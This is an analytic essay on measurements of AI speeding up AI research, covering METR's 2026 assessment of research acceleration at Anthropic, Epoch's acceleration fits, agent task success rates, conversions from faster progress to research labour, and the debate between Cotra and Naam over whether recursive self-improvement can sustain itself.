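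| AI Futures Model, November 2026 | the same, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | the same | the same, plus retraining | superhuman AI researcher in February 2027 |

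## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November 2026 because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the development of new models there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

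### How METR reached its estimate

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

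The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

Unreleased models matter to this result because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it. METR dated such models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

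### How firm the doubling is

METR gave the 1.9 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the analysis, for example by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also used evidence it could not publish to reach its overall judgement, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

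The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The choice of baseline alone can make this much difference, since 29 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 but 1.4 times a baseline of 21.

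A jump combined with a faster trend also fits the data. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the trend afterward was 1.63 times as steep as before. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper trend keeps adding to capability, whereas a jump from one unusually good model adds to it only once.

Anthropic's newest models solve most of the tasks in the benchmarks, so scores increasingly depend on the few hardest ones. The tasks also all have clear goals, unlike much of research.

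The result still surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it credited AI with most of the increase, perhaps 80%. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

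If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). The AI Futures Project used the same 1.7 figure in its November forecast.

METR's interviews suggest that AI helps researchers test more ideas. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models, although researchers saw "signs of life".

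### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

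Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks would have been among the most useful data for a model of takeoff. Outsiders could have used the progress estimates to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power, and the bottleneck estimates to judge how soon a shortage of chips or a task that AI cannot do might cap the speed of research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check how METR reached that view.

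Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was accurate but made the company seem further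 from the threshold than its own data did.

### Earlier accelerations with other causes

Progress can accelerate even if AI systems do none of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether four measures of capability had sped up: its own index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

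Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, while the fourth, WeirdML V2, showed none. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and they then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

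This acceleration began in 2024, when AI did little AI research. Its likely causes are a new way of training models and more computing power spent on each answer. So a doubling or tripling of the pace of progress is not enough to show that AI is improving itself. That part of METR's conclusion has to rest on its interviews and redacted evidence.

The sevenfold acceleration in the fall of OpenAI's pretraining loss has the same problem. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal model. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

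The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it had been unable to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition.

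The size of the fall is compatible with this. The loss fell from about 0.99 in 2022 to just under 0.8 in late 2026, an average of about 0.05 a year. A company that had scaled up steadily could have reached the same loss without any break in the trend. The explanation is unproven, but it doesn't assume any contribution from AI.

Broader capability indices do not show the break. One possible reason is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR researchers proposed this in December, as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

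### Which research tasks AI completes

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

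A success rate is not a speed-up, because people have to explain each task, check the result and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining and checking take 20 minutes, and a failed attempt saves no time:

| Agents' success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 159 minutes | 1.1 |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 117 minutes | 1.5 |
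| 25% (model-serving code) | 155 minutes | 1.2 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 58 minutes | 3.1 |

On these assumptions, a researcher who used to split the day equally between monitoring and writing model-serving code would work only 1.7 times as fast, because the coding would now take up most of the time, as in Amdahl's law.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose. They probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, which makes the rate higher than it would be across all research tasks. But as agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, and the rate would then understate the improvement.

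Spending on agents has grown quickly too. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run them, and by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea raises them as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its activity figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

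### From faster progress to research effort

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

First, software is only one source of progress. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with training computation and better software each contributing a factor of about 3.2. Doubling the pace means 100-fold growth a year. If training computation still grows 3.2-fold, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 32, which is 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2, so it must improve three times as fast as before.

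Second, labour is only one input to better software, because researchers also need chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour:

| Overall speed-up from AI | Software's share of earlier progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
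| 2 | one half | 3 | 9 times |
| 2 | two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 1.7 | one half | 2.4 | 5.8 times |
| 1.7 | two thirds | 2.05 | 4.2 times |

Third, faster progress uses up ideas sooner. Suppose software is twice as efficient as it would have been at the old pace, and β is 0.5. Keeping up the new pace then takes 41% more research effort, which requires twice as much labour. A fivefold increase in labour that was enough at the start would have to become tenfold. Cotra suggests the present figure is about ten, with wide uncertainty.

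This is an increase in speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some would duplicate each other's work.

The answer depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. With equal weights and σ at 0.83 instead of 1, tripling research effort requires multiplying labour by about 12. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour could double research effort. METR's result is therefore evidence against such a low ceiling, provided that Anthropic did not give its researchers many more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which is different from the number of chips available for experiments.

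### Staff surveys and lines of code

Cotra notes that a tenfold increase fits what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Under the assumptions above, 12 times as much labour would make software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the polls are consistent with METR's estimate. But METR rightly treated them as very loose evidence.

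People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks software developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026) attributes part of this to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff in 2026. Repeating the experiment proved impractical because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

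Surveys can also be badly designed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk, and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons.

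Even an accurate answer about how much AI speeds up a task may not show how much it speeds up research. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has worked 18 times as fast on that chart, but might not have built it without AI because it was not worth three hours.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it doesn't measure the value of the work either. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa uses the figure to estimate the actual gain, though not all of his METR colleagues agree with his analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many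 lines for the same function, they are only about twice as productive.

Kwa's central estimate, about 2.5, is far below Cotra's estimate of ten. The dates differ by several months, and Kwa counts only help with coding. But with eight times as much code, a tenfold gain would require other research work to speed up more than 12-fold. Either Anthropic's researchers were getting far more help by October, or one of the estimates is wrong.

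### What the data reveal about effort and recalcitrance

Of the three quantities in Bostrom's equation, these studies measure the rate of improvement best, but only for well-specified tasks at one company. They measure effort indirectly, through spending, code and completed tasks. None of them measures recalcitrance, so it has to be calculated by dividing effort by the rate of improvement.

The result depends heavily on how much research labour is estimated to have risen. If labour rose tenfold while progress doubled, each unit of progress now takes five times as much labour. If labour rose only 2.5-fold, each unit takes 1.25 times as much. Ideas getting harder to find would explain only part of either increase, because chips for experiments may also have become scarcer relative to labour, and training computation, which supplies much of the progress, did not speed up.

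Crossover is also hard to locate from these data. Cotra estimates that taking AI away would cut Anthropic's research labour to a tenth. But taking the people away would stop most of the important work, because AI cannot yet do it alone. Bostrom defines crossover by adding up separate contributions from people and the system, which works poorly when each depends on the other.

### Cotra's and Naam's readings

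Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much.

The effect of a doubled pace of research depends heavily on how strongly progress compounds. Suppose Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each gain that used to take a year. The first such gain takes half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, so the whole series fits into one year, as in the earlier example with p = 2. If the pace doubles only after each gain that used to take two years, the series takes two years. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the next year brings two years of progress at the old rate.

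METR's public figures compare the average pace of progress before and after October 2025, so they can show that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that impressive gains on benchmarks bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He adds that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

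Cotra agrees with that last point, which is the third step of her conversion. But in September Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that argument but doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a threshold for a rough comparison. If r is 1, research effort has to rise by about 15% for each point on the capability index. If AI's help was negligible in February 2025 and had multiplied labour by ten by October 2026, while AECI rose about 39 points, then research effort rose about 3.2-fold, or 3% per point, assuming labour and experiments are equally important. That is a fifth of the threshold, which is at the lower end of Naam's range even though the calculation uses Cotra's estimate of labour.

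Two changes would bring the loop much closer. With r at 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%. AI's contribution may also have grown mostly in recent months. If labour was 2.5 times its old level in the spring, as Kwa estimated, and ten times by October, effort rose about 6% per point over that period. The 6% figure combines estimates from two very different methods, so it may reflect the difference between the methods more than any real change.

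If the acceleration compounds as Cotra describes, AECI or a harder successor should start to rise much faster than 29 points a year over the coming year. If Naam is right about diminishing returns, the pace should instead level off or fall unless Anthropic adds chips and staff faster than before.
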